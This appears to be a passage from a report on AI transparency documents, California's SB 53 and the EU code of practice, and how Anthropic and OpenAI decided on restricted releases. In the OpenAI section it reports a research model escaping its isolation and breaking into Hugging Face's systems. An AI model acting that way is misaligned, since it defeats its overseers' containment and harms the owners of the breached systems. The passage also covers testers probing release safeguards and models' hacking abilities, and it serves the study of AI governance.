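| The same cards | Risk section with substantive information | 2% |
| About 97,900 models, 2026 | Information on technical limitations | 17% |
| The same models | Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| 18 popular models, 2026 | Content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

The figures for 97,900 models come from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which used software to extract standard fields. They are probably too low. The software found no information on intended use for any model, although some well-known cards have whole sections on it. One is the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites among the 18 popular models in the last row.

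Popular models have better cards, and those cards matter more because more people use the models. Cards can still lack detail. In a varied sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, but roughly 60% mentioned uses the model was unsuitable for.

All these studies use published cards, so they can only measure levels 1 and 2. A developer who decided against releasing a model because of its risks would usually not publish a card, so these studies would miss that decision.

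### What the law requires of the largest developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and its code of practice explains how they can comply.

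| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act |
| Company-wide document | Public framework for managing catastrophic risks | Safety and security framework, sent to the EU's AI Office |
| Document for each new model | Public transparency report that summarises the risk assessments | Safety and security report, sent to the AI Office |
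| What the public can read | Both documents, with some redactions | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risks |

Developers can include the Californian report in a system card. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document explaining how it meets both sets of requirements. It wrote that its older voluntary policy remained the foundation and that the new document applied the relevant parts. The framework covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models only its staff use. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. So far the laws seem to have led these companies to write up procedures they largely had already, much as the IETF's 1993 rule confirmed an existing habit.

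California's law and the EU code both go beyond requiring documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into an obligation. Signatories of the EU code promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In both cases the company sets most of the standard itself, and it can make that standard harder to break by wording it vaguely.

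There seems to be no systematic study yet of how well developers comply or how specific their reports are. Researchers could start with the Californian reports, which are public. They can't study the EU's model reports in the same way because those go to the regulator.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, and did not offer it to the public. These organisations could use it only for cybersecurity.

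Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains how this happened. Early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got access on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic wrote that it limited the release "based on these findings".

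This is a clear level 5 change, but it was not triggered by a threshold set in advance. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, harmful behaviour by the model itself and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The hacking tests are in a separate chapter.

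In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, readers disagreed about the footnote. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have found a specific threat of a kind the policy wasn't meant to catch. Both can be true. Anthropic acted without its policy requiring it to, but a safety policy has a weakness if the danger that most worries the company falls outside it.

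Reporting requirements don't explain the decision either. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it to discuss publicly how the model affects its latest risk assessment. California's law may also have required a report, since it can apply to a release to selected partners. But Anthropic could have met both requirements by describing the hacking results in full and selling the model to everyone. The requirements could have had an indirect effect if staff ran some of the tests because they knew they would have to report on them, but only internal records could show whether that happened.

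Outside pressure is harder to assess. Anthropic had given the model to outside groups, including government organisations, for testing. It doesn't report that any of them asked for a restriction, but a private request might not appear in a system card.

The test results are the best explanation, and the one Anthropic gives. However, a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is, so independent evidence matters. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it "a step up" over earlier ones. The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days.

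*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed for Mythos Preview, one of which is exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

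The other skill is finding flaws, and the evidence for it is mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

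Anthropic therefore had a real reason for caution, even if it was less certain about one skill than its announcement suggested. Epoch AI's review came two months after the decision and relied partly on results from Anthropic and its partners, so it can support that reason but can't rule out other influences on the company.

### The general release of Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved on from its belief that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

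According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release, the underlying model was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered it in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but comes with classifiers, programs that detect requests in risky areas such as hacking and biology. When they detect a hacking request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

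Anthropic's staff and outside testers, including AISI, tried to get past these barriers, and Anthropic concluded that doing so was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The risk findings affected the details of the product as well as who could have it. After tests identified which abilities to withhold, Anthropic built software to withhold them (a level 4 change).

The system card looks more like a record of these decisions than their cause. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models and updated the card to match. On 25 June it corrected the card's summary, which had described the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low" when the full assessment was "very low". This error matters little to staff who have the test results, but it could mislead a customer or regulator who reads only the summary.

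### OpenAI's reviews before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, links releases to thresholds more directly. Under this policy, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had reported a similar ability in Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had decided beforehand that such a finding would require stronger safeguards. Someone still had to judge whether the evidence met the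 definition and when the risks were "sufficiently" small, so the threshold limited the company's discretion without removing it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what happens between training and release. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that models pass through three stages: research in isolation, use by staff and release to the public. Before each move, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Before a public release it runs more tests, and it also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It publishes the results in a system card, but the decision to go ahead depends on the review.

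OpenAI tightened these requirements after a research model escaped its isolation in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This incident seems to have prompted the change more than any duty to publish did. Anthropic also cited incidents in a later system card, where it attributed part of its risk assessment to its greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

A company's description of its own reviews doesn't show that they ever stop anything, but there is some evidence from a court case. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee asked for information or more data before its final review. A delayed release is a level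 5 change, and court testimony is stronger evidence than a policy document. But the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or the committee's concerns, or show whether OpenAI made the models safer in the meantime.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously. If it became a rule, a weak argument could stop training while developers can still change the model. However, a company that judges its own argument could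 approve a weak one, so the rule's effect would depend largely on whether anyone independent had the power to refuse.
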